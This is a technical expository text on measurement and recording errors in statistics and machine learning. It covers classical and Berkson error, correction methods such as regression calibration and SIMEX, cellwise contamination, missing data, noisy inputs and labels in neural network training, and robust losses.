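Keogh and White (2014), in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*, warn that with several variables classical error can bias a coefficient in any direction. An effect that an analyst finds may therefore not be real. Suppose we add a second variable z to the example. It has no effect on y, and researchers record it exactly, but it has variance 1 and a covariance of 1 with x. Regressing y on w and z gives a coefficient of 1.5 for w and 0.5 for z. Because z contains information about x that w lacks, the regression attributes part of x's effect to z.

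Classical error also makes curves look straighter. If x is normal with mean zero, y = x + x², and λ = 0.8, the best prediction of y from the recorded value w is 0.8w + 0.64w² plus a constant. The error multiplies the linear coefficient by λ and the quadratic coefficient by λ², so the curved part shrinks more.

Other errors depend on the true value. Keogh and White describe a model in which w = ψ + θx + u, where ψ is a constant shift and θ differs from 1. If heavy eaters under-report so much that θ is 0.5, the fitted slope in the example is

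2 × 0.5 × 4/(0.25 × 4 + 1) = 2,

which is correct, but only because two biases happen to cancel. With var(u) at 0.5 instead of 1, the slope would be 2.67, which exaggerates the effect.

The error can also depend on the outcome. For example, people who have fallen ill may remember their past diet differently from healthy people. Epidemiologists call this differential error, and it can also bias results in either direction. According to *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects*, errors unrelated to the outcome do bias estimates towards "no effect" on average. One exception is when the same questionnaire asks about both the exposure and the illness, because a person's errors in the two answers may then be related.

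### When Berkson error leaves the slope alone

Substituting x = w + u into y = βx + noise gives

y = βw + (βu + noise).

Since u is independent of w, the term βu acts as additional noise, and least squares estimates β without bias but less precisely. If β is 2 and both u and the original noise have variance 1, the total noise variance rises to 5. If the assigned values have variance 4, the analyst then needs about six times as many records to reach the same precision as with the true values.

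This result assumes a straight-line relation and exact assigned values. If researchers estimate an island's average dose from a few readings, the average contains a classical error, which shrinks the slope. *Does Timing Matter?* fitted lines to synthetic datasets of 50 points, and under both types of error the confidence intervals were wider for the recorded values than for the true ones. An analyst therefore can't identify the type of error from a wide interval, and needs to know how the values were obtained.

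### Correcting for the error

Attenuation multiplies the slope by λ, so an analyst who knows λ can undo it by dividing the fitted slope by λ. In the example, 1.6/0.8 gives the true slope of 2. However, a single recorded value per person contains no information about λ. The best way to estimate it is with a validation sample, a group of people for whom researchers also obtain the true value. But nobody can observe a person's usual diet, so researchers often repeat the measurement instead.

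If two measurements of the same person have independent errors, they share only x, so their covariance is var(x). In the example, the covariance is 4 and the variance of a single measurement is 5, so λ = 4/5 = 0.8. Averaging the repeats also helps, because averaging k measurements reduces the error variance to var(u)/k. The slope would be 1.78 with two measurements per person and 1.88 with four.

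Regression calibration uses this information to replace each recorded value w with the best prediction of the true one. The analyst regresses the second measurement on the first and on the other variables in the model, then computes the predicted value for everyone. True values vary around these predictions much as they vary around assigned values under Berkson error, so the slope is again unbiased. Carroll and Ruppert (2002) note that in linear regression the method amounts to the correction for attenuation. Keogh and White add that it works approximately for logistic regression, which predicts probabilities.

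Regression calibration requires errors that are unrelated to the outcome and, if it uses repeats, independent from one occasion to the next. Somebody who always leaves sweets out of the diary makes the same error both times, so the errors are not independent. If half of the error variance in the example persists in this way, the covariance of the repeats is 4.5, the estimate of λ is 0.9 and the corrected slope is only 1.78. Repeats cannot reveal a persistent error or the constants ψ and θ, so Keogh and White recommend trying several plausible values for these to see how much the conclusion changes. A more accurate instrument can help, but *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* recommends the same kind of sensitivity analysis if that instrument is also imperfect.

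In simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX), the analyst adds random noise of known variance to the recorded values, refits the model, and repeats this with more noise. The analyst then extrapolates the trend in the estimates to estimate what they would be if the data contained less noise.

| Total error variance | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| 1 (the data as recorded) | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.14 |
| 0 (extrapolated with a straight line) | 1.82 |
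| 0 (extrapolated with a quadratic) | 1.94 |
| 0 (extrapolated with the exact curve) | 2.00 |

The exact curve is 8/(4 + v), where v is the total error variance. In more complicated models the analyst does not know the curve and has to choose one, so the correction is usually approximate. *mecor* (2021), a paper on software for such corrections, credits SIMEX to Cook and colleagues, and regression calibration to Gleser and to Carroll and colleagues.

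SIMEX requires a value for var(u), which determines how far back to extrapolate. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* points out that without validation data, both methods can use an assumed error variance taken from the literature or from experts. In the example, assumed values from 0.5 to 1.5 give corrected slopes from 1.78 to 2.29. That range is more informative than the uncorrected slope of 1.6, which amounts to assuming that the error variance is zero.

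*Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* explains that a correction removes bias but does not restore precision. With 10,000 records, the corrected slope has a standard error of at least 0.011, compared with 0.005 if the analyst had the true values. The need for extra information is probably a larger obstacle to correction than the loss of precision. STRATOS, an international initiative on methods for observational studies, reports that only a minority of published papers adjust for measurement error.

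The analyst needs the corrected slope of 2 to estimate what would happen to y if people changed x. The uncorrected slope of 1.6 is better for predicting y for new people whose x is recorded with the same kind of error. Its average squared prediction error is 4.2, compared with 5 when a slope of 2 is applied to w.

### Batch effects and Wasserstein contamination

Laboratories usually analyse samples in batches, and a new reagent or a slightly warmer room can shift every result in a batch. Suppose a laboratory measures all the patients' blood on Monday, when its machine reads 0.3 too high, and all the healthy volunteers' blood on Tuesday. The 0.3 difference looks like an effect of the disease. Collecting more samples in the same way does not remove it, and repeating the measurements on Monday does not reveal it, because they all contain the same error. If the laboratory divides both groups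 at random between the two days, the shift affects them equally, and the analyst can compare people within each batch. Measuring some of the samples on both days would reveal the size of the shift.

Sometimes the analyst doesn't know the batches, or doesn't trust a simple model of the shift. Wasserstein contamination requires only a limit on the average size of the errors. In terms of couplings, the Wasserstein distance between the clean distribution D and the observed distribution P is

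W(D, P) = min over couplings of E‖A − B‖,

where A comes from D, B comes from P, and ‖A − B‖ is the distance between them. An adversary may choose any P with W(D, P) ≤ ρ. Shifting half of the records by 0.3 uses up 0.15 of this allowance.

As before, the sample mean moves by at most ρ, but a least-squares slope can move much further. With an allowance of ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move one record in a million by 100,000 units. If it does this to x in the example, the variance of the recorded values rises from 4 to about 10,000, and the fitted slope falls from 2 to nearly zero.

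Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for a different estimator. It finds the well-behaved distribution closest to the observed data under a weakened Wasserstein distance, and returns the regression coefficients for that distribution. The weakened distance compares only the averages of certain functions of the data, which are either linear everywhere, or zero up to some point and linear beyond it. As with total variation, the distance is weakened because a finite sample can be far from the distribution that produced it.

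The theorem needs three limits on the clean data:

- The coefficient vector has length at most R, where R is at least 1.
- The residuals from the best linear predictor have a mean square of at most σ₂².
- In every direction, the covariates and the residual together have an average absolute third power of at most σ₁³.

With enough records, the estimator's average squared prediction error on clean data is then at most

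σ₂² + a term of order σ₁^(3/2) R^(5/2) √ρ + R⁴ρ².

The first term would be present even without corruption. The limit on third powers restricts how many clean records can have extreme values, so the search cannot return a distribution with a few enormous values like those in the example. The limit on the coefficients matters because an error in a covariate changes the prediction by the error times the coefficient.

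When ρ is small, the extra error is of order √ρ, so making the recording errors 100 times smaller reduces the extra error by a factor of only 10. With d covariates, the number of records needed is of order d/ρ² + 1/ρ⁴. For 100 covariates and ρ = 0.1, that is 20,000 records, ignoring constants. Since ρ has the same units as the data, the analyst has to choose sensible scales for the variables. Zhu and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for the simpler task of estimating second moments, under somewhat stronger assumptions.

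Normal classical error with variance 1 moves each value by 0.8 on average, so Wasserstein contamination with ρ = 0.8 covers it. But an analyst who knows that the error is classical and knows its variance can remove the bias completely in a large sample. The Wasserstein guarantee requires much weaker assumptions about the errors, but it only limits the bias.

### One wrong cell in a sound record

In a table with a row for each record and a column for each variable, a typing error usually spoils one entry and leaves the rest of the row intact. Under cellwise contamination, each cell keeps its clean value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise receives an arbitrary one. In the simplest version the cells go wrong independently, so a row with d cells contains at least one error with probability

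1 − (1 − ε)^d.

If each cell is wrong independently with probability ε, a row of d variables has at least one wrong cell with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^d. With 1 per cent of cells wrong and 100 variables, this is 63 per cent. In *Cellwise Outliers*, Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) give an example in which 5 per cent of cells are wrong, which spoils 51 per cent of rows with 14 variables and 97 per cent with 70. One of the three remembers seminar talks in Zürich in the early 1980s that presented this formula as an open problem, but the model did not appear in print until 2009.

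Most robust methods for contamination of whole records accept or downweight each row as a unit, and they need a majority of clean rows, which they lack when 63 per cent of the rows contain errors. Even an analyst who knew which rows were affected would have to discard 63 per cent of the data to remove the 1 per cent of values that are wrong.

Rotating the data rotates the Tukey median and the geometric median in the same way. Hubert and colleagues show that any estimator of the centre with this property can break down when about 1/d of the cells in each column are wrong, where d is the number of variables. For 100 variables, that is 1 per cent. An adversary can change one cell in each row so that the row adds up to a million, spreading the changes evenly across the columns. All the records then lie on the same distant flat surface, and the estimate has to lie there too.

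The coordinatewise median, which did badly when whole records were wrong, does not have this weakness. Only 1 per cent of each column is contaminated, so for standard normal data each median moves by at most 0.013. No equally simple method exists for covariances or regression, which depend on how the columns vary together.

#### How cellwise methods find the errors

Cellwise methods use the relations between columns to check each entry. The Detect Deviating Cells algorithm, or DDC, predicts every cell from the other variables in its row, using robust regressions with one predictor at a time, and combines the predictions. It flags a cell if the recorded value is far from the prediction. Hubert and colleagues apply it to data on 297 cars. The Ssangyong Rodius is recorded as reaching 60 miles per hour in 0 seconds, an error that is obvious from that column alone. DDC flags the recorded width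 of the Fiat 500 Abarth, which is not extreme among cars in general but is too small for a car with its top speed and acceleration.

If a record combines a small height with a large weight, either number could be wrong, and it may be impossible to tell which from these two variables alone. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023) point out in *Challenges of cellwise outliers* that other variables related to height and weight may settle the question, so in this respect having many variables is an advantage.

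After flagging the cells, the analyst can treat them as missing and use the rest of each row. Newer methods combine flagging and estimation. The cellMCD method starts from a robust estimate of the means and covariances, flags the cells that fit it badly, re-estimates them from the remaining cells, and repeats. A penalty for each flagged cell keeps the method from discarding too many, and by default it must retain at least three-quarters of every column. It is much slower than methods for whole rows. In a timing test by Raymaekers and Rousseeuw with 1,000 rows and 50 variables, it took 25 seconds, while its rowwise counterpart took 2 seconds and an older cellwise method took more than three and a half minutes.

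Recording errors also matter when a fitted model is used on new records. Ordinary regression multiplies an extreme entry by its coefficient, which can produce an absurd prediction. The cellLTS method, which Hubert and colleagues also describe, makes its prediction only after replacing any suspicious cell with a value that fits the rest of the row.

It also matters whether an error occurs before or after the data are transformed, because many calculations combine columns. Templ (2026), in *Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex*, studies data on the parts of a whole, such as the shares of 50 chemical elements in a soil sample. Analysts of such data usually take the logarithm of each part divided by the geometric mean of all the parts. If an instrument doubles the reading for lead, the transformed value for lead rises by 0.68 and each of the other 49 falls by 0.014, so one wrong cell becomes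 50. A method that assumes independent errors in the transformed table then uses the wrong model and may flag the wrong element.

### Missing entries

A missing entry is like a wrong cell whose location is known, which makes it easier to handle. Hubert and colleagues include missing cells, wrong cells and wrong rows in a single model, and several of their methods handle all three at once. The effect of a missing value on an estimate depends mainly on why it is missing.

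Suppose half of a town's adults are under 50, with an average systolic blood pressure of 120, and the other half are older, with an average of 140. The overall average is 130. If a clerk loses a random tenth of the readings, the values are missing completely at random. The average of the rest is still about 130, and the analyst loses only some precision.

If the clinic instead records everyone under 50 but only a random half of the older adults, the average of the recorded values is 126.7. Statisticians call the unrecorded values "missing at random", a confusing term for gaps that depend only on something the analyst has recorded, in this case age. The analyst can get 130 again by averaging each age group separately and weighting the two averages equally. Methods that fill in a missing cell from the rest of its row also assume that values are missing at random.

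The hardest case is when values are missing for reasons related to the values themselves. Suppose the half of older adults with higher pressures stay away. If older adults' pressures are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15, those who attend average 128. Weighting the age groups equally now gives 124, which is further from the truth than the unadjusted average in the previous case. The recorded values would look much the same in a town where older adults really averaged 128. To tell the two situations apart, the analyst would need outside information, such as the usual spread of blood pressure at that age or readings from some non-attenders whom the clinic visited.

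The reason a value is missing sometimes gives information about it. A laboratory instrument may report nothing when a concentration is below its detection limit. An analyst who knows the limit can use it as an upper bound on the missing value. Filling in the average of the recorded values would give too high a number, because they all lie above the limit.

### Noise in a network's training inputs

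Errors in the recorded inputs distort a network fitted by squared loss, as they do a regression line. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, the network learns the average of y for each recorded input w, not for each true input x. Because several true inputs could have produced the same w, the learned function is a smoothed version of the true one. A straight line becomes flatter, and a sharp step becomes a gradual slope.

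Engineers often add such noise on purpose. According to Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, early work showed that this can improve a network's performance on new data. Christopher Bishop explained the reason in 1995. If the added noise u has a small variance s² in each input and is independent of everything else, the average squared loss of a function f is approximately

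E[(y − f(x + u))²] ≈ E[(y − f(x))²] + s² E‖∇f(x)‖²,

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the steepness of f at x. The approximation leaves out a term involving the curvature of f, which roughly averages out once the network fits well. Training with noise is therefore almost the same as training on clean inputs with a penalty for steepness. Such a penalty is a form of regularization, which means discouraging complicated functions so that the network does not fit accidents of its training data.

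For a straight line f(x) = bx the formula is exact, and it gives the attenuated slope from before. With var(x) = 4, a true slope of 2 and s² = 1, the part of the loss that depends on b is

4(2 − b)² + b²,

which is smallest at b = 1.6. Epidemiologists regard the shrinkage as a bias to remove, and engineers use it to steady a network that would otherwise fit too closely. Whether it helps depends on how much data there are and how smooth the true function is. With few examples, a flexible network may develop steep bumps between them, and the penalty suppresses these. With plenty of data, the same penalty also flattens real features.

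Noise already in the records is less useful than noise added during training. An engineer can draw new noise each time the network trains on an example, so the network cannot memorise it. A recording error stays the same, so a large network can fit it exactly.

#### Learning from images that are mostly noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested how much input corruption a network can tolerate when the labels are correct. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on three sets of small greyscale images, of handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. They replaced each pixel in the training images, with probability p, by a random brightness, which is cellwise contamination with ε = p. They left the test images clean.

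People can hardly recognise the training images when three-quarters of the pixels are replaced. The networks still correctly classified 80 to 90 per cent of the clean digits and 70 to 80 per cent of the clothing and characters, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

The explanation turned out to be simple. At very high noise levels, a network behaves approximately like a centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class whose average it most resembles. In symbols, it chooses the class i with the largest value of

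(1/d) Σ xₖ(mᵢₖ − mₖ),

where xₖ is the brightness of pixel k in the new image, mᵢₖ is the average brightness of that pixel in class i, mₖ is its average over all classes, and d is the number of pixels.

These averages remain useful under heavy corruption because independent errors cancel. Suppose a pixel has an average brightness of 0.9 in one class of digits and 0.4 in another. With 90 per cent of pixels replaced, the averages become about 0.54 and 0.49. With 6,000 images per class, chance moves each average by about 0.004, so the difference of 0.05 is still clear, although it can't be seen in any single image.

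Tahmassebpur and colleagues derived the rule mathematically for infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss, and found that it holds for any number of layers and many types of unit. They also predicted that the ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to

(1 − p)² d N/C,

where N is the number of training images and C the number of classes. Going from 90 to 95 per cent corruption therefore requires four times as many images to compensate. Networks with 2,048 units per layer matched the theory closely at high noise levels, but began to depart from it when p fell below about 0.9. With less noise, they learned something more complicated than class averages.

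The result concerns fully connected networks, simple images and errors that are independent from pixel to pixel. A scratch on the lens would put the same error into every image, which averaging would not remove. If the scratched camera took the pictures of only one class, the network could learn to recognise the scratch, much like the batch effect in the blood samples.

In another experiment, Tahmassebpur and colleagues corrupted the digits in both the training and the test data. For each level of test noise, the networks did best when trained with about the same level of noise. This agrees with the regression example, where the slope of 1.6 gave better predictions for inputs with the same errors. Cleaning the training data thoroughly can thus make a network worse if its future inputs will be as noisy as the training data were before cleaning. But for any given level of training noise, the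 networks did best on clean test images, so it is still worthwhile to record inputs more accurately when the network is in use.

### Testing for recording errors

The most direct test is to measure some things again. For classical error, half the variance of the difference between two measurements estimates the error variance, var(u). Keogh and White suggest plotting the standard deviation of each pair against its mean, which shows whether the error grows with the size of the quantity. The second measurement should come from another day, instrument or batch if possible, since otherwise both may share the error the test is meant to find.

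Researchers can adapt SIMEX to a network by adding noise to the training inputs in known steps, retraining at each step and plotting the accuracy. A steep fall at the first small step suggests that the noise already in the data is also lowering accuracy, and that better measurements would raise it. Extrapolating the plot back to zero noise is less reliable than in regression, because nobody knows the right curve for a network. The test images should include a clean set and a set with the noise expected in use, because the best amount of training noise differs between them.

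Researchers can test a cellwise method by damaging cells whose correct values they know. Blanking some cells shows how accurately the method fills them in. If they blank only random cells, the test reveals little about how the method handles values that are missing because they are high, so it helps to blank the highest tenth of a column as well. Swapping cells is a harder test. If two people in a table exchange weights but keep their own heights, the weight column still contains the same numbers, so no check of that column alone can find the error. A method can find it only by using the relation between height and weight, and only if the two people differ enough that the swapped weights don't fit their heights.

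## Wrong labels and outlying targets in neural network training

A wrong label is also a recording error, but a label can't be slightly wrong the way a blood pressure reading can. The label "dog" on a photograph of a cat names a different class. When a network predicts numbers instead of classes, the equivalent error is an outlying target, a recorded value far from the true one. Robust estimators can handle such records when the analyst wants a mean or a few regression coefficients. But a neural network often has more weights than training examples, and can then fit the wrong records as closely as the correct ones.

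### Memorising the wrong answer

Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues showed this in 2016 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They gave every training photograph a random label and trained ordinary image networks on them. The networks learned essentially all of the random labels but did no better than chance on new photographs.

When a straight line is fitted to data, a point far from the line through the others keeps a large residual, and a robust loss can use that residual to limit the point's influence. A neural network can memorise a wrong label, after which the residual is close to zero and no longer distinguishes that record from correctly labelled ones.

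Later work showed that memorisation is slower, and often less harmful, than the experiment might suggest. Networks usually learn the patterns that many examples share before they learn individual exceptions. When some labels are wrong, accuracy on clean test data tends to rise at first and then fall as the network starts to fit the errors, so stopping training early is a simple defence. David Rolnick and colleagues reported in 2017 that a network still recognised more than 90 per cent of handwritten digits after they had added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. In 2020 Vitaly Feldman and Zhang found that memorising some examples helps, because a correct example of a rare kind may be the only one in the training data.

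The harm from wrong labels depends on whether the network copies single examples or pools many. Suppose that photographs fall into ten classes and 60 per cent of the training labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. A method that gives each new photograph the label of the most similar training photograph will be right about 40 per cent of the time. A method that uses the most common label among the 25 most similar photographs will nearly always be right, provided all 25 really belong to the same class as the new one. On average, about ten of their labels will be correct, and fewer than two will name any particular wrong class.

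A network also has no true set of weights to compare with the fitted ones. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but none of the predictions. In a network of ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, multiplying the weights into a unit by 1,000 and dividing the weights out of it by 1,000 also leaves the predictions unchanged. The breakdown point of a network, the share of wrong records that can make it arbitrarily bad, must therefore be defined in terms of its predictions.

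### Where the wrong labels go

Researchers describe label noise with a transition matrix T. Its entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j, so each row adds up to 1. Under symmetric noise with K classes, every label is wrong with the same probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes. Under class-dependent noise, the probability of an error depends on the classes involved. For example, people often mistake cats for dogs but rarely for lorries. Under instance-dependent noise, the probabilities also vary between examples of the same class, so no single matrix describes the errors. For example, a blurred photo of a cat is more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

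How label errors are distributed among the classes can matter more than how many there are. With ten classes and 60 per cent symmetric noise, 40 per cent of cat photographs are labelled "cat", and about 6.7 per cent have each of the other nine labels. The true label is still by far the most frequent. If all the errors go to one class, such as "dog", then 60 per cent of cat photographs are labelled "dog", and a network that learns the most frequent label will be wrong about every cat.

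Symmetric noise also leaves the ranking intact when the classes overlap. If an input belongs to class j with probability pⱼ, its recorded label is j with probability

η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) pⱼ.

This rises with pⱼ as long as η is below 1 − 1/K, or 90 per cent for ten classes, so the most likely label stays the same. Class-dependent noise can change it. Suppose an unclear photograph shows a cat with probability 0.55 and a dog with probability 0.45, and one cat in five is labelled "dog". The recorded label is then "cat" with probability 0.44, so "dog" becomes the more likely label even though 80 per cent of cats are labelled correctly.

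(Some experimenters create "60 per cent noise" by replacing 60 per cent of labels with a random one of the ten classes. A tenth of the replacements restore the correct label, so only 54 per cent are wrong.)

Learning theory has its own versions of these models for classification with two classes. Under Massart noise, each input x has its own probability η(x) of a wrong label, which is unknown to the analyst but never above some limit η below 1/2, so the correct label is more likely than the wrong one at every input. Agnostic noise has no such limit, so the labels in one region may be wrong every time. In 2019, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos found a fast algorithm that learns a linear rule under Massart noise with an error rate close to η, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Under agnostic noise, finding a linear rule that fits even 51 per cent of the labels is NP-hard in the worst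 case, even if some linear rule fits 99 per cent.

### Losses that limit a label's pull

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. Minimising it is a form of maximum likelihood, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. A simple alternative is 1 − p, which researchers call the mean absolute error. Generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, lies between the two, approaching cross-entropy as q tends to zero and equalling 1 − p when q is 1.

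The losses differ most in how they treat labels that contradict the network's prediction. The table gives the pull of one example on the score of its recorded class, the number that the last layer converts into a probability.

| Probability given to the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.5 | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
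| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Suppose a photograph is labelled "dog" and the network gives that label a probability p of only 0.01. Under cross-entropy, the label has nearly its maximum influence on training, while under the loss 1 − p it has almost none. The disadvantage of 1 − p is that it also reduces the influence of correct labels early in training. A network with ten classes starts by giving about 0.1 to every label, so each label has only a tenth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. Training is therefore slow, and the network may never learn the difficult examples.

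Talak, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models*, review a stricter justification for such losses. A loss is noise-tolerant if the weights that minimise its average are the same with and without the noise. For 1 − p and symmetric noise the proof takes only a few lines. The probabilities add up to 1, so the losses for all K possible labels add up to K − 1, whatever the network predicts. If the average loss for the true labels is ℓ, the average for the recorded labels is

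(1 − η)ℓ + (η/(K − 1)) (K − 1 − ℓ) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) ℓ + η.

With ten classes and 60 per cent noise, this is ℓ/3 + 0.6, which is smallest where ℓ is smallest. The argument works for noise rates up to η = 1 − 1/K, the same limit as before.

Cross-entropy fails this test because its minimiser reproduces the recorded frequencies, 40 per cent for "cat" and 6.7 per cent for each other class. But the network would still choose "cat". Both losses therefore lead to the right answers with unlimited data and symmetric noise, and they differ in practice because networks memorise limited samples. Talak and colleagues object to the definition for a similar reason. By the same standard, squared loss counts as robust to any outliers that average zero, although a single one can ruin the fit in a finite sample.

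### Correcting the loss with an estimated matrix

An analyst who knows T can train the network to predict the true label while comparing it with the recorded one. The network outputs probabilities pᵢ for the true classes. The computer converts them into probabilities for the recorded labels,

qⱼ = Σ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ (summing over i),

and applies cross-entropy to q instead of p. For the unclear photograph, the network's 0.55 for "cat" becomes 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, which matches the recorded frequency. The training therefore has no reason to push the 0.55 down, and in use the analyst reads off p and ignores T.

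This works even when most labels are wrong. Suppose there are ten classes in a circle, and 60 per cent of each class carries the label of the next one. An analyst who knows the matrix can tell that a photograph whose label would be "dog" with probability 0.6 and "cat" with probability 0.4 shows a cat. Without the matrix, the data fit another explanation equally well, in which the photograph shows a dog and 40 per cent of each class carries the label of the previous one, and more data would not help the analyst choose between them. At 90 per cent symmetric noise even the matrix is useless, because every class then has the same distribution of labels.

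The analyst can estimate T by carefully relabelling a random sample. With 100 relabelled examples of a class, an entry of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.05. Alternatively, the analyst can train an uncorrected network, pick the inputs it assigns most confidently to each class, and use its predicted probabilities for those inputs as that class's row of T. This assumes that these inputs belong to the class and that their labels are wrong as often as those of other inputs in the class. The second assumption fails under instance-dependent noise, because people label the clearest photographs most accurately.

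### Selecting and reweighting examples

Since networks learn shared patterns first, examples with wrong labels tend to have high losses early in training. Many methods use this by training for a while, discarding or downweighting the examples with the highest losses, and then continuing. In co-teaching, one such method, two networks select examples for each other, so that a network's own mistakes are not simply reinforced. If a small set of correctly labeled examples is available, a method can instead weight the training examples to reduce the loss on that set.

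Talak and colleagues show that robust losses and reweighting are closely related. Let rᵢ be the ordinary loss of example i, and let a robust loss σ(rᵢ) flatten as rᵢ grows. Under suitable conditions, minimising the sum of σ(rᵢ) is equivalent to minimising

Σ (uᵢrᵢ + Ψ(uᵢ))

over the network's weights and over an importance uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example, where Ψ is a penalty that depends on σ. The best uᵢ is the slope of σ at rᵢ. For 1 − p this slope is p itself, so training with that loss amounts to using cross-entropy and trusting each label as much as the network currently believes it. For a loss that stops growing at a cut-off c, uᵢ is 1 below c and 0 above it, which is the rule of discarding high-loss examples.

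Their algorithm alternates between training the network with the current uᵢ and updating the uᵢ, which are interpreted as probabilities that the examples are clean. It also adjusts the cut-off during training, so the user does not have to guess it. In one demonstration, a network reconstructed a three-dimensional scene from images in which 80 per cent of the training pixels were wrong. This is consistent with the limit of one half for worst-case contamination, because that limit allows for an adversary who makes the wrong pixels agree on a false scene. Scattered errors do not favour any particular false scene.

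Correct examples that are unusual or difficult also have high losses. In *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025) describe this as a trade-off between robustness and diversity. Keeping only typical examples removes many errors, but it also removes the borderline examples from which a network learns the boundaries between classes. Keeping the hardest examples works well on clean data, but on noisy data it keeps the errors too.

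Their own method selects a small training set in three steps:

1. A previously trained network turns each example into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar examples lie close together.
2. The computer finds the geometric median of the embeddings, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.
3. It adds examples one at a time, each chosen to bring the average of the selected set closer to that median.

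An example far from the centre can still be selected if another on the opposite side balances it. Acharya and colleagues prove that, when less than half of the data is arbitrarily corrupted, the average of the k selected examples approaches a neighbourhood of the clean mean at a rate of 1/k, compared with 1/√k for random selection. That neighbourhood may be large, because the geometric median's error can grow with the number of variables, and embeddings often have hundreds. A photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog" still has an ordinary embedding and can stand out only among the photographs labelled "dog", so the method has to select examples within each labelled class to detect it.

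### Tracing harmful examples

Sometimes an engineer starts from a mistake and wants to know which training examples caused it. Retraining the network without each example in turn would answer the question but takes far too long. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed an approximation in 2017 that applies the classical influence function to networks. Removing a training example z from n examples changes the loss on a test example by about

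(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z would change with each weight, ∇L(test) does the same for the test example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how strongly the other examples keep the weights from shifting when z is removed. A negative result means that z is harmful, because removing it would lower the test loss. The engineer ranks the training examples from most to least harmful and has somebody check the labels at the top of the list. The test examples need correct labels, since a wrong one would make correctly labeled training examples that contradict it look harmful.

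The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. Both assumptions often fail for large networks, whose weights may be quite different after retraining. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (Ghosh and Jana, 2026) reviews the resulting doubts. Later studies found that the calculated influences can be hard to interpret. They are often a good approximation of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which measures how the network would change if it had to stay close to its present weights and predictions. That quantity can still identify mislabelled examples, so the ranking is useful for deciding what to inspect, but it is poor evidence of what retraining would do.

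### Outlying targets and the density power divergence

For networks that predict numbers, the standard method is least squares, which amounts to maximum likelihood if the noise is normal. Ghosh and Jana replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind maximum likelihood with the density power divergence, also called the β-divergence. Between the density g of the data and the density f of the model it is

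∫ (f^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) f^β g + (1/β) g^(1+β)) dy.

As β tends to zero this becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and at β = 1 it is the integrated squared difference between the two densities. With normal noise of standard deviation s, the pull of a record with residual r is proportional to

r · exp(−βr²/(2s²)).

For β = 0.3, the exponential factor is 0.86 at a residual of one standard deviation, 0.26 at three and 0.02 at five. Under this loss, the influence of a distant record falls back towards zero, whereas the Huber loss only caps it. Training starts from a robust estimate of s based on the median, then alternates between improving the weights with s fixed and re-estimating s with the weights fixed.

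The main theorem gives this method a breakdown point of 1/2 for every β above 0 and up to 1, and gives least squares a breakdown point of zero. Breakdown here means that the prediction at some training input, or the estimated s, grows without limit. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- Without contamination, some setting of the network describes the data correctly, with independent noise from a distribution such as the normal or the logistic.
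- At every input, the target is wrong with the same probability ε, and the inputs themselves are correct.
- The wrong targets have a density that does not become too concentrated, and they move off towards infinity.
- The weights and s minimise the loss exactly. The training procedure guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement.

The theorem also assumes that each input has a distribution of targets, most of it clean, but a real training set usually has one target per input. If a large network fits every target exactly, right or wrong, all residuals are zero and the loss falls without limit as s shrinks. The method sets a lower bound on s, but memorising every target can still give a lower loss than the correct fit. The guarantee therefore does not rule out memorisation, and in practice a small network or limited training has to prevent it.

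Ghosh and Jana tested the method on artificial data from seven known functions, with 1,000 datasets for each. The table shows 1,000 times the average squared error on clean test data for two of these functions. The first is a curve that oscillates faster and faster. Each of its datasets has 800 records with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and the wrong targets are on average 2 too high. The second is a surface with three bumps. Each of its datasets has 200 records, and the researchers replaced both the inputs and the targets of the wrong records with distant values.

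| Loss | Curve: 0% wrong | 10% | 30% | Surface: 0% wrong | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 12.6 | 70.2 | 410 | 4.8 | 56.2 | 230 |
| Absolute | 13.7 | 14.8 | 25.6 | 5.2 | 64.6 | 220 |
| Huber | 13.1 | 14.9 | 66.7 | 4.4 | 48.2 | 224 |
| Tukey's biweight | 13.2 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Density power, β = 0.1 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 315 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 91.3 |
| Density power, β = 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

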